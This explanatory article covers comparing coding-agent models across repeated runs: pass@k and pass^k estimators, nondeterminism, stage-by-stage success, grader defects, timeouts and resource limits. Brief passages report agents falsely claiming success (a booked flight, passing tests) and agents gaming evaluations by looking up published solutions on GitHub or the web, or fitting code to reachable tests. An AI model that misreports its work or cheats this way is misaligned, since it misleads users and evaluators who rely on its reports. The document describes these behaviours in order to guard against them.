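# Comparing language models on repeated software development runs: success rates, small samples and run-to-run noise

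## What a development run is, and why identical runs differ

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading files, writing code and running commands. It uses the results to continue until it stops or hits a limit. Coding agents can now turn a written request into a small working program. Someone choosing between models will often give each one the same project a few times, count how many attempts produce a working program, and perhaps grade the programs as well. But the same model, given the same project twice under the same conditions, may produce a working program the first time and a broken one the second. Anyone comparing the models therefore has to distinguish this variation from a real difference between them.

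### From a one-page request to a program

Suppose a bookkeeper wants a command-line tool (a program that a user starts by typing its name in a terminal) that reads a bank's transaction file and prints spending by month. The task is to build this tool from a one-page description of the file format, the options and what should happen when a line is malformed.

The model only produces text. A program called the harness sends it the request, runs the commands it writes, returns their output and determines when the session ends. A configuration is one model, one harness and one set of settings, such as how long the model may reason and how many steps it may take. People compare configurations even when they mention only the models. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together.

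In the bookkeeper's case, the agent must follow a fixed workflow: write down the requirements, sketch a design, write the code, build the package and test it. Each step is a stage with its own check. The build stage, for instance, passes if the tool installs on a clean machine. A run is one complete attempt at the task, starting in an empty directory with no trace of earlier attempts. The artifact is what the run leaves behind, here the code, design notes and tests. Anthropic separates the transcript of a run from its outcome, since an agent can report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Similarly, a closing message that the tests pass is part of the transcript, and you have to check the artifact to know whether the tool works.

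*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark close to this example. In each of its 186 tasks, the agent gets a written specification, an empty workspace and four hours, with no network access. The graders copy the finished code into a fresh container, install it and run hidden tests, and the run succeeds only if every test passes. Success rates for the thirteen models ranged from 11.7 percent of runs for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 67.7 percent for Claude Opus 5.

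### Success as a draw

If the task, the configuration and the rule for success stay fixed, one can treat each run as an independent draw that succeeds with an unknown probability $p$, the success rate. If $c$ of $m$ runs succeed, the observed share $c/m$ estimates $p$, though after only five runs the interval around that estimate is wide. This approach assumes that $p$ stays constant and that no run affects another. These assumptions fail if a provider replaces the model behind an unchanged name halfway through the comparison, or if a cache carries files from one run into the next.

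Evaluators report three quantities built on $p$. The first, pass@1, is simply the chance that a single run succeeds, so it equals $p$. The chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds goes by the name pass@k, and the chance that all $k$ succeed is pass^k:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75 percent of the time. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row (pass^k, with k = 3) is 0.75³, or about 42 percent, while its chance of at least one success in three attempts (pass@k) is about 98 percent. Pass@k is the relevant figure if the bookkeeper can test several candidate tools and keep a good one, but pass^k matters more if the agent's work goes straight into use.

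Since $p$ is unknown, both quantities need estimates from the $m$ runs at hand. The standard method counts subsets. There are $\binom{m}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ runs out of $m$; $\binom{m-c}{k}$ of those picks contain only failures, and $\binom{c}{k}$ contain only successes. Hence

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{pass\textasciicircum}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

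Suppose three of five runs succeed. The five runs form ten pairs. One pair contains two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.9, and three pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.3. Estimates counted this way are right on average. Substituting 3/5 for $p$ in the formulas would give 0.84 and 0.36, and estimates made that way are on average too low for pass@k and too high for pass^k.

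With five runs and $k = 5$ there is only one subset, so on a single task the estimate of pass@5 is 1 if any run succeeds, and the estimate of pass^5 is 0 unless every run succeeds. These estimates are informative only when averaged over many tasks, or when $m$ is well above $k$.

### Why identical runs part ways

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software randomly draws one according to those probabilities. This sampling is the most obvious source of variation, and it is controlled by a setting called temperature. A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, while at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable one. In theory, temperature 0 should make every run the same.

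In practice it does not, because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add up the numbers for each request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation at temperature 0 to this. The server's load, which no single user can see or control, therefore changes the last digits of the results and occasionally which token ranks first.

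The company's researchers sent a Qwen3 model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the computing routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slows the server (a timing test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26), and only people who run the model on their own machines can use it.

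Tools and timing also cause variation, which changes to the model server can't remove. A test may exceed its time limit on a busy machine and finish on an idle one, or a command may print a timestamp or temporary file name that changes each run. The machine also affects how often runs succeed. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a difference of as much as 6 percentage points between runs with the most and fewest resources.

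Small differences between runs can grow because the harness appends every token the model writes, and every reply from a tool, to the text from which the model produces its next step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, both asked to add a method to the Paginator class in the web framework Django. The two runs wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th, one continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". The first run assumed a file path, searched only that file, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

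Runs usually diverged this early. For DeepSWE-preview, a model with extra training for coding, the median pair of runs diverged at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were token 9 and token 32. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the effect, because a difference has more of the run left to affect. That is plausible, but they did not compare short tasks with long ones.

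### How far the scores move

The same study measured how these splits affect scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects in which unit tests check whether the agent's repair works. The researchers combined three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two harnesses, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and ran each combination at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0. Each of the twelve configurations attempted every task ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. A sweep, meaning one attempt at each of the 500 tasks, produces the kind of score that most papers publish, so each configuration had ten such scores.

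The gap between the lowest and highest of a configuration's ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Devstral-2 on nano-agent at temperature 0 had the widest gap, with scores from 60.6 to 66.6 percent. The standard deviation between sweeps ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across configurations, with a median of 1.5. A gain of two or three points measured from one sweep of each agent may therefore be due to chance.

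Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation for any of the six pairs of model and harness, and it increased it for four. It also sometimes lowered scores considerably. DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent dropped from 31.4 to 20.4 percent, while Devstral-2 on the same harness hardly changed (63.5 and 63.8 percent).

The spread across repeated attempts was much larger than the spread in sweep scores. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4 percent, a pass@5 of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 of 15.5 percent, a gap of 37.4 points between the last two. The study's often-quoted figure of 24.9 points is its largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5. If every task had the same 34.4 percent success rate, the formulas above would give a pass@5 of 88 percent and a pass^5 of 0.5 percent. The real figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks, almost never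 solves others, and succeeds or fails by chance on the rest.

From the spread between sweeps the researchers worked out how many a reliable comparison needs. If $\Delta$ is the true difference between two configurations and $\sigma$ the standard deviation between sweeps, each configuration needs

$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

sweeps. The values $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$ stand for a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For a difference of 2 points and the median $\sigma$ of 1.5, this gives 2 × (2.8 × 0.75)² ≈ 8.8, so nine sweeps.

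| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 sweeps | 36 sweeps | 51 sweeps |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine sweeps of 500 tasks come to 4,500 runs per configuration. A team that runs each model five times on one project has only five individual successes or failures per model, and these vary far more than sweep averages over 500 tasks. The formula also assumes that $\sigma$ is known. Because $\sigma$ can't be estimated from a single sweep, the table's entries of 1 apply only for someone who has already measured the noise.

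The three models in the study are no longer among the strongest, but newer models also vary from run to run. In October 2026, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues ran seven models five times on each of 100 tasks written by working engineers (*ExpertCrowd-SWE*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in similar shares of their runs. Opus 5.5 earned it at least once on more tasks (pass@5), while Astra earned it all five times on more tasks (pass^5), so which model ranks higher depends on the metric.

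| Configuration | Source | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | Bjarnason and colleagues | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | Bjarnason and colleagues | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Vrdoljak and colleagues | 26.6% | 47% | 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Vrdoljak and colleagues | 23.4% | 36% | 15% |

Scores on a single task can vary drastically between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work in a web browser, with partial credit between 0 and 1. One task asked the agent to process an expense claim across three applications. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in three runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, although every run began from the same restored state. Qwen was far ahead in the first run and far behind in the third, so a comparison based on one run each could have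 favoured either model. Shi and colleagues attribute the variation to early choices, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed step, which can leave the agent too few steps to recover.

They picked that case because it is striking, so it is weak evidence of how common such swings are. *AgentLens* (2026) gives a better idea of the frequency. It ran one configuration with the mid-range model GLM-5.1 through the same 32 test points five times. The configuration passed 15 points every time and failed one every time, while its results on the other 16, half of the set, changed from run to run.

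### How many repeats evaluators use

Mark Chen and colleagues introduced the pass@k estimator for code generation in 2021. Repeated runs also vary in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that two sets of five training runs of the same algorithm can look like they came from different algorithms.

Bjarnason and colleagues describe a single run per task as standard practice, but a number of current evaluations of coding agents use three to five. The coding agent index in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* averages three attempts, and Ding and colleagues ran each model four times. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the UK AI Security Institute's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page gives three repetitions as standard and five for the leaderboard. The leaderboard of its successor, Terminal-Bench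 2.1, also uses five. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a minimum of three in the guidance for MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning work. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark on web applications, ran its evaluation three times for closed models and once for open ones. Because these evaluations cover many tasks, they produce far more runs in total than five runs of the bookkeeper's tool. Three attempts at each of the 322 tasks in the Artificial Analysis index make 966 runs per configuration.

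## Deciding what counts as a completed workflow

The success rate $p$ means nothing until evaluators define a successful run. They should write the definition down before the first run, because after seeing the results they may unintentionally favour a model. For example, if one model's tools work but lack design notes, evaluators may be tempted to decide that design notes were never required.

### From a list of stages to a yes or no

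Start with the stages of the workflow and give each one a check that a script or a person can answer with yes or no. Then mark the checks that a run must pass. For the bookkeeper's tool, the list might look like this:

| Stage | Required check | Optional check |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The document covers every option and error rule in the request | It lists open questions |
| Design | Every module in the design exists in the code | |
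| Code | The program starts and prints its help text | A style checker finds no faults |
| Build | The tool installs on a clean machine | |
| Tests | The evaluator's hidden tests all pass | A file of a million lines takes under ten seconds |

A run succeeds if it delivers an artifact and passes every required check. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GAMEASG-BENCH*, express such a rule as a product for their benchmark, in which agents build small browser games:

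$$s = d \cdot e \cdot \prod_i c_i$$

Here $d$ is 1 if the run delivered a valid artifact, $e$ is 1 if the grading ran to the end, and each $c_i$ is 1 if the artifact passed required check $i$. Each is otherwise 0, and a single 0 makes the product 0. Optional checks do not enter the formula.

Every required check has to follow from the request the agent received. *BACKENDFORGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents build web services, gives the example of a command to delete a record that does not exist. One service may return an error code and another a success code, and both are reasonable. Unless the specification defines which to return, a test that accepts only one adds a hidden requirement. Similarly, if the bookkeeper's request doesn't mention months without spending, no test should require a row of zeros for them.

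The build check needs a clean machine because a program may depend on a library that the agent installed but did not list. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) compared the libraries that three coding agents listed with those their programs actually loaded. The lists were often inconsistent, redundant or incomplete, and functional tests did not detect these problems.

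It is also worth running all the checks on a known good solution, which should pass, and on a deliberately broken one, which should fail. Zhang and colleagues ran their checks on a reference version of each of their 47 games, and all 47 passed.

The definition also includes limits on time and cost. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 were timeouts, ranging from 18 percent with the Gemini CLI harness to 68 percent with Claude Code. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with the Codex harness than with Terminus-2, but most of that gap disappeared when the researchers extended the time limits up to 32-fold, so it had mostly reflected differences in speed. Where a limit was too tight, they raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and its tests needed. This ensures that a correct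 solution can finish, but someone who can leave the agent running overnight may want a much longer limit.

A dollar cap affects models very unequally. In the BackendForge runs, Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5.55 per task on average and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.09.

The final tests should also be out of the agent's reach, because otherwise it can fit its code to the tests instead of the request. In GameASG-Bench, agents could read the specification, but the checks ran in a separate container after the agent had stopped. Even limited feedback from the tests can help an agent pass them. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 2 of the 56 BackendForge tasks under the normal rules, and 7 when it could ask during the run whether its service passed the hidden tests. The answer named only the phase that had failed.

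### Strict success and the share of checks passed

The alternative to a yes-or-no outcome is partial credit, usually the average share of checks that the artifacts pass. The two measures can give very different results. In GameASG-Bench, GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 93.2 percent of the checks that test each game in a browser, the highest of the nine configurations, but it fully succeeded on only 26 of the 47 games (55.3 percent).

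One of its failures was *Diner Dasher*, in which the player serves customers by dragging items to them. The game loaded and passed all the checks on its source code, but dragging an item with a real mouse or finger did nothing, so nobody could play it as intended.

The choice of measure can also change the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol passed a larger share of the browser checks than Claude Opus 5 (91.3 against 90.4 percent) but completed fewer games (21 against 24). In *SWE-Bench Mobile*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to add 50 features to a large social media app. GLM-4.6 in the Codex harness completed more of the tasks than GPT-5.2 in the Cursor harness (12 against 8 percent) but passed fewer of the individual tests (19.6 against 27.4 percent).

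Strict success is the better main measure for a workflow because the user needs a program that works. It loses information, though, since a tool that fails one check in twenty counts the same as an empty directory. If the task is so hard that every model fails all five runs, strict success can't distinguish the models, but the share of checks passed might. That share depends on how many checks the evaluator wrote for each feature, so twenty easy checks on option names can outweigh the one check on whether the monthly totals are right. It makes sense to report both measures and to state beforehand that strict success is the main one.

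### How stage reliabilities multiply

A run that must pass every stage succeeds less often than any single stage does. If $q_j$ is the probability that a run passes stage $j$ after passing all the earlier ones, then

$$p = \prod_j q_j$$

If each stage succeeds 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, a six-stage workflow succeeds 73.5 percent of the time (0.95⁶) and a twenty-stage workflow 36 percent. For a six-stage workflow to succeed 95 percent of the time, each stage would have to succeed about 99.1 percent of the time.

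The equation always holds for probabilities defined this way. The result can be wrong when people insert rates that they measured separately, such as how often a model writes good code from someone else's finished design. Those rates work only if the stages are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. Real stages are rarely independent. An agent that misreads the bank's file format while writing the requirements will probably carry the mistake into the design, the code and its own tests.

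The overall success rate can depend heavily on whether different checks fail on the same runs. Suppose six checks each fail 5 percent of runs. If the same runs fail all six, 95 percent of runs succeed overall, but if no run fails more than one check, only 70 percent do.

Failures clustered in this way on GameASG-Bench. An average game had about seven checks on the source code, two on startup and eleven on core behaviour, and GPT-6 Astra passed 98.0, 99.0 and 92.7 percent of these, respectively. If the failures had been independent, it would have completed about 36 percent of the games. It completed 55 percent because many of its failures fell in the same games.

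The pass@k formula also applies to retries of a single stage. If each stage allows two independent attempts, its success rate rises from 95 to 99.75 percent, and the success rate of a six-stage workflow rises from 73.5 to 98.5 percent. These figures are optimistic because they assume the agent can detect that its first attempt failed, which it can't do if only a hidden test would reveal the fault. The attempts also may not be independent, since an agent that misunderstood the request may well make the same mistake again.

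Retries that the agent makes within its limits are part of the run. If the evaluator restarts the agent after a failure, that is a new run, and counting the two runs as one success turns pass@1 into pass@2.

### Counting survivors stage by stage

A stage table shows where runs fail. Suppose five runs of the bookkeeper's task go as follows:

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs that passed | Share of those that reached it | Share of all five |
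|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 5 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Design | 5 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | 5 | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| Build | 4 | 3 | 75% | 60% |
| Tests | 3 | 2 | 67% | 40% |

The shares in the fourth column multiply to the overall result of 40 percent. Shares for later stages are based on fewer runs. Only three runs reached the tests, so one more success among them would have raised that stage's share from 67 to 100 percent.

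Comparing such figures between models is even riskier. Suppose only one of a second model's five runs reaches the tests, and it passes. The model then has a 100 percent pass rate at the last stage but an overall success rate of 20 percent. That one run may also have been unusually good. Comparisons between models should therefore use the last column, with the raw counts beside it. The fourth column is useful mainly for finding out what went wrong.

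Tao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *QPipe*, report a real case. Their system uses language models to turn written requests into programs for quantum computers, in eight stages. They ran three models three times on each of ten requests, and counted how many of the 30 runs passed each stage:

| Stage | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing, analysis, planning and encoding (four stages) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
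| Writing the code | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Review | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Combining the results | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Verification | 28 | 14 | 0 |

Half of DeepSeek's runs failed at the review stage, and only one failed after it. Llama passed the first four stages in all 30 runs but never produced working code. Partial credit by stage would still give it 50 percent, and the table doesn't show how it would have handled the last three stages.

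These counts already include some retries, because the coding stage could repair its program after an error and the reviewer could send the program back a limited number of times. Repeating the whole run also helped. DeepSeek produced a final result in half of its runs, and in at least one of three runs for eight of the ten requests. If each run had an independent 50 percent chance of producing a result, three runs would produce at least one 87.5 percent of the time, but ten requests are too few to conclude much from the difference between that and the observed 80 percent.

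"Final result" here means only that the program ran and returned a number. Tao and colleagues measured the quality of that number separately, so requiring a good solution for success could have lowered the counts.

### Timeouts, crashes and other awkward endings

Some runs end without an artifact to grade, or with one that the agent did not produce fairly. How evaluators count these runs can determine which model scores higher. Suppose model A has three successes and two timeouts, while model B has four successes and one faulty program. If the evaluator drops the timeouts, A leads with 3 out of 3 against 4 out of 5. If the evaluator counts the timeouts as failures, B leads with 4 out of 5 against 3 out of 5.

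Zhang and colleagues report both versions for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which they ran with three limits on the number of turns the agent could take:

| Turn limit | Games that reached grading | Successes | Share of graded games | Share of all 47 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 7 | 70.0% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 32 | 13 | 40.6% | 27.7% |
| 120 | 47 | 18 | 38.3% | 38.3% |

The agent completed more games each time it was given more time, but leaving out the unfinished runs makes it seem to get worse, because the short limit removed most of the games it would have failed. SWE-Bench Mobile avoids this problem with a fixed denominator. Every rate covers all 50 tasks and 449 tests, and if an agent delivers no patch because of a timeout or an error, the task counts as failing all its tests.

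The same reasoning suggests a rule for each kind of awkward ending:

| Outcome | Effect of excluding the run | Effect of counting it as a failure | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout or cost limit | Flatters slow or expensive models, whose hardest runs disappear | Makes speed and cost part of the score | Failure |
| Missing output | Judges the model only on the runs in which it delivered something | Matches what the user receives | Failure |
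| Infrastructure failure | Leaves models with unequal numbers of runs, and may remove more of the long ones | Blames the model for a fault in the machine or network | Replace with a new run and report both |
| Human rescue | Hides how often the agent needs help | Measures unaided work, but ignores how little help was needed | Failure, with rescued runs listed separately |
| Refusal | Judges the model only on work it accepts | Treats a refusal like a broken program | Failure, with refusals listed separately |
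| Rule-breaking | Lets a model that cheats when stuck shed its likely failures | Costs the model a run that it might have completed honestly | Failure |

Infrastructure failures need the most care, since replacing a failed run gives the model another chance. The evaluator should decide whether to replace it from the logs, without knowing which model was running or how the artifact scored. If the agent's program used up the machine's memory, the agent caused the failure. A fault in the model provider's service is harder to classify, because it has little to do with the model's ability to write software, but reliability is part of what customers pay for.

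Runs that break the rules are hard to spot from scores alone, because they can rank at the top. In an August 2025 study, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, discovered that its agent had sometimes found the human-written solution on GitHub, and excluded those runs. That is reasonable for estimating how well one model writes code when the evaluator left the solution accessible. In a comparison, though, excluding these runs favours the model that looks for the answer more often, so it is better to block access to the solution and rerun every model.

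### When the grader is wrong

A grader can pass a bad program or fail a good one. Guo and colleagues show how large the first error can be. They began with 7,250 tests for their 56 web services, then used language models to search for gaps. They added a new test only if it exposed a fault in their own reference service, a reviewing model traced it to the written specification, and the repaired reference passed all the tests. This added 640 tests, an increase of 8.8 percent.

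| Configuration | Tasks completed, original tests | Tasks completed, all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33 of 56 (58.9%) | 10 of 56 (17.9%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 31 of 56 (55.4%) | 16 of 56 (28.6%) |

The two models swapped places in the ranking. Many of the new tests covered faults that are easy to overlook, such as a service that lets one user see another's data. Part of the drop in pass rate is inevitable, since under strict scoring each added test is another way to fail. But all the new requirements were in the specification from the start, so most of the services that passed the original tests did not meet it.

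Code can also pass every test and still be unfit for use. In its August 2025 study, METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the hidden tests in 38 percent of its runs. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and found none ready to merge into the project. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and METR estimated that those four needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, mostly on missing tests, documentation and formatting.

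The sample was small and the model is now old. A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), asked four project maintainers to review 296 patches by five models without telling them who had written each one. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The maintainers' judgments were noisy, since they accepted only 68 percent of human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The estimate of one half allows for this. Whether a patch needs to be mergeable depends on how the code will be used. A bookkeeper who only runs the tool can rely on good functional tests, while a team that has to maintain the code should make review one of the required checks.

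Graders also reject valid solutions. Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. In 57 percent of these the tests did not match the instructions, in 43 percent an outside resource such as a software package had changed since the release, and in 29 percent the machine or its limits caused the problem (some tasks had more than one defect). After the repairs, agents' pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15 percent to above 50 percent, because the old tests had been rejecting valid solutions. The largest gain Terminal-Bench (2026) reports for any configuration is 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code.

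The ranking of the 19 configurations barely changed. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.958, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Some configurations still moved by up to three places, so the overall stability doesn't much help someone choosing between two close competitors.

Such defects are common even in well-known benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some have tests that require details missing from the request, and others have tests that check so little that incomplete work passes.

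A homemade check for the bookkeeper's tool will probably have faults too. The easiest way to find these faults is to read a few passing and failing artifacts from each model. If a check is wrong, the evaluator should correct it and regrade every model's artifacts, so all the artifacts need to be kept. Correcting only the failures that look unfair would give only some models a second chance.

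## Giving every model the same conditions

Even with sound checks, a comparison can mislead if one model had more memory, more time or a faster server than another. Adding runs averages out the variation between identical runs, but it doesn't reduce this kind of advantage.

### Noise and bias

Run-to-run variation is noise. It pushes an observed success rate up in one sample and down in the next, and it averages out over many runs. Bias pushes the same way every time. If model A works on a better machine than model B, and this raises A's success rate by $b$, the observed difference between them settles at

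$$(p_A - p_B) + b$$

however many runs the evaluator adds.

Suppose models A and B would both succeed in 60 percent of runs under equal conditions, but A runs on a better machine, which raises its success rate to 66 percent. With five runs each, the standard error of the observed difference is about 30 points, much larger than the 6-point bias. With 1,000 runs each, the standard error is about 2 points, so A will probably appear clearly better, and the extra runs will have made the evaluator more confident in a false result. With only five runs per model, a bias of a few points is a minor concern, but some differences in setup shift scores by tens of points.

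A disturbance such as an hour of slow service adds noise to the comparison if it affects runs of every model, but biases the comparison if it affects all the runs of just one model.

### What to hold equal and what to record

| Condition | Hold equal | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | One release throughout, with automatic updates off | Name and version |
| Prompt | Same request and same starting files | Full text |
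| Reasoning setting | One rule, such as each vendor's default | Setting and tokens used |
| Model and provider | One exact model identifier for all of a model's runs | Identifier and provider |
| Memory and processor | Same guaranteed amount and same ceiling | Both amounts |
| Time limit | Same limit | Which runs reached it |
| Parallel runs | Same number at once | That number |
| Network access | Same permitted addresses | What the agent could reach |
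| Date | Same days for all models | Start time of each run |

Some conditions are hard to equalise. For example, one company's "medium" reasoning setting may not match another's. *Skill Roulette* (2026) used the default setting in each vendor's own harness on October 10, 2026, which was medium for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and low for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. This is reasonable because many users never change the default, but it does not make the two models reason the same amount.

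A setting may also have no effect. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), a study from Shandong University, ran seven models in three harnesses. Claude Code sent a reasoning level to the locally served Qwen models, but the server ignored it. Recording the tokens each run used helps reveal such cases.

The number of parallel runs matters because runs that share a server can slow each other down. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) found that a version of the open model Gemma 4 wrote 38.1 tokens per second when serving one request and 31.2 per request when serving four at once. Under an eight-minute limit, that reduces the most an agent can write from about 18,300 tokens to about 15,000.

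Network access can affect results very differently from model to model, even when every model has it. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could reach the web, where the fixes for their tasks were published. DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix in 312 of 439 runs, and Claude models in 4 of 445. Among the DeepSeek and Qwen runs, 96 percent of those that fetched the fix passed, against 71 percent of those that never used the network. The two groups may have faced different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the advantage exactly. Liu and Han discarded all these results and blocked the network. Because the harness OpenCode downloads its search program at first use, they then had to install that program beforehand.

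### Taking turns

Running all of model A's attempts on Monday and all of model B's on Tuesday mixes the difference between the models with the difference between the days. To avoid this, interleave the runs in rounds. Each round contains one run of every model, in an order drawn at random:

| Round | Time | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday morning | B, A, C |
| 2 | Monday evening | C, B, A |
| 3 | Tuesday morning | A, C, B |
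| 4 | Tuesday evening | B, C, A |
| 5 | Wednesday morning | C, A, B |

When each round has one run per model, a slow machine on Monday evening gives each model one slow run, and if the money runs out after round 4, each model still has four runs. The runs in a round can start together if there is enough capacity.

Nguyen tested an agent built on Gemma 4 and two modified versions of it without interleaving their runs. The original solved 20 of 30 tasks. The modified versions, tested later in separate sessions, solved 17 and 15. The load on the machine differed between sessions, so Nguyen could not tell how much of the drop came from the modifications.

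Interleaving can't ensure equal conditions across providers, since one company's service may be overloaded while another's is idle. Spreading the rounds over several hours and days makes the result depend less on any one period of poor service. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because its service responded more slowly at busy times, but did not measure the effect.

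Each run also needs a fresh environment. An agent that finds an earlier run's code can copy it, and with interleaved runs that code would often come from another model. The home directory needs to be reset along with the project folder, because some harnesses keep session histories and notes there. The software consultant Naresh Jain had agents build the same web service ten times under each condition. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026) reports that every attempt had its own container and a new home directory, with no memories carried over.

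### How resource limits change the score

In February 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on memory and processor limits. The company had noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard, and that up to 6 percent of tasks were failing because of container errors. Anthropic's cluster reserved exactly the resources the benchmark recommends for each task and killed any container that exceeded them, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The service behind the leaderboard allowed such spikes.

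Anthropic's engineers then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strictly enforcing the recommended amounts (1x) to setting no limit. They used the same Claude model, harness and tasks throughout.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

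Up to about three times the recommended amounts, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Success rose by no more than chance could easily explain (p = 0.40), because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Between 3x and no limit, errors fell by 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4. Agents could now install large libraries or run tests that needed a lot of memory, so the benchmark became easier as well as more stable.

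One task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some language models begin by installing the usual Python data-science libraries, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. A tight limit favours models that do this by default, so the choice of limit can affect which model wins even when every model gets the same one.

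It is unclear how often this happens. Anthropic found that the effect had the same direction but varied in size across several of its own models, and it did not rigorously test other companies' models. The effect also depends on the benchmark. SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources, and on 227 of them, with ten runs each, five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each container a set amount of resources and capping its use at a separate, higher ceiling. The ceiling should be chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the guaranteed amount met this test and removed almost two-thirds of the infrastructure errors. The test is somewhat lenient, since a difference within noise can still be real. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points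 unless the setups are documented and match.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers applied this method in version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. Even a generous common limit can hold back one model, however. Sonnet 5 sometimes hit the time limit or its own limit on output length, and it used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, against 6.5 billion for Opus 5. A setting that allows longer outputs might have helped, but the maintainers had left it off.

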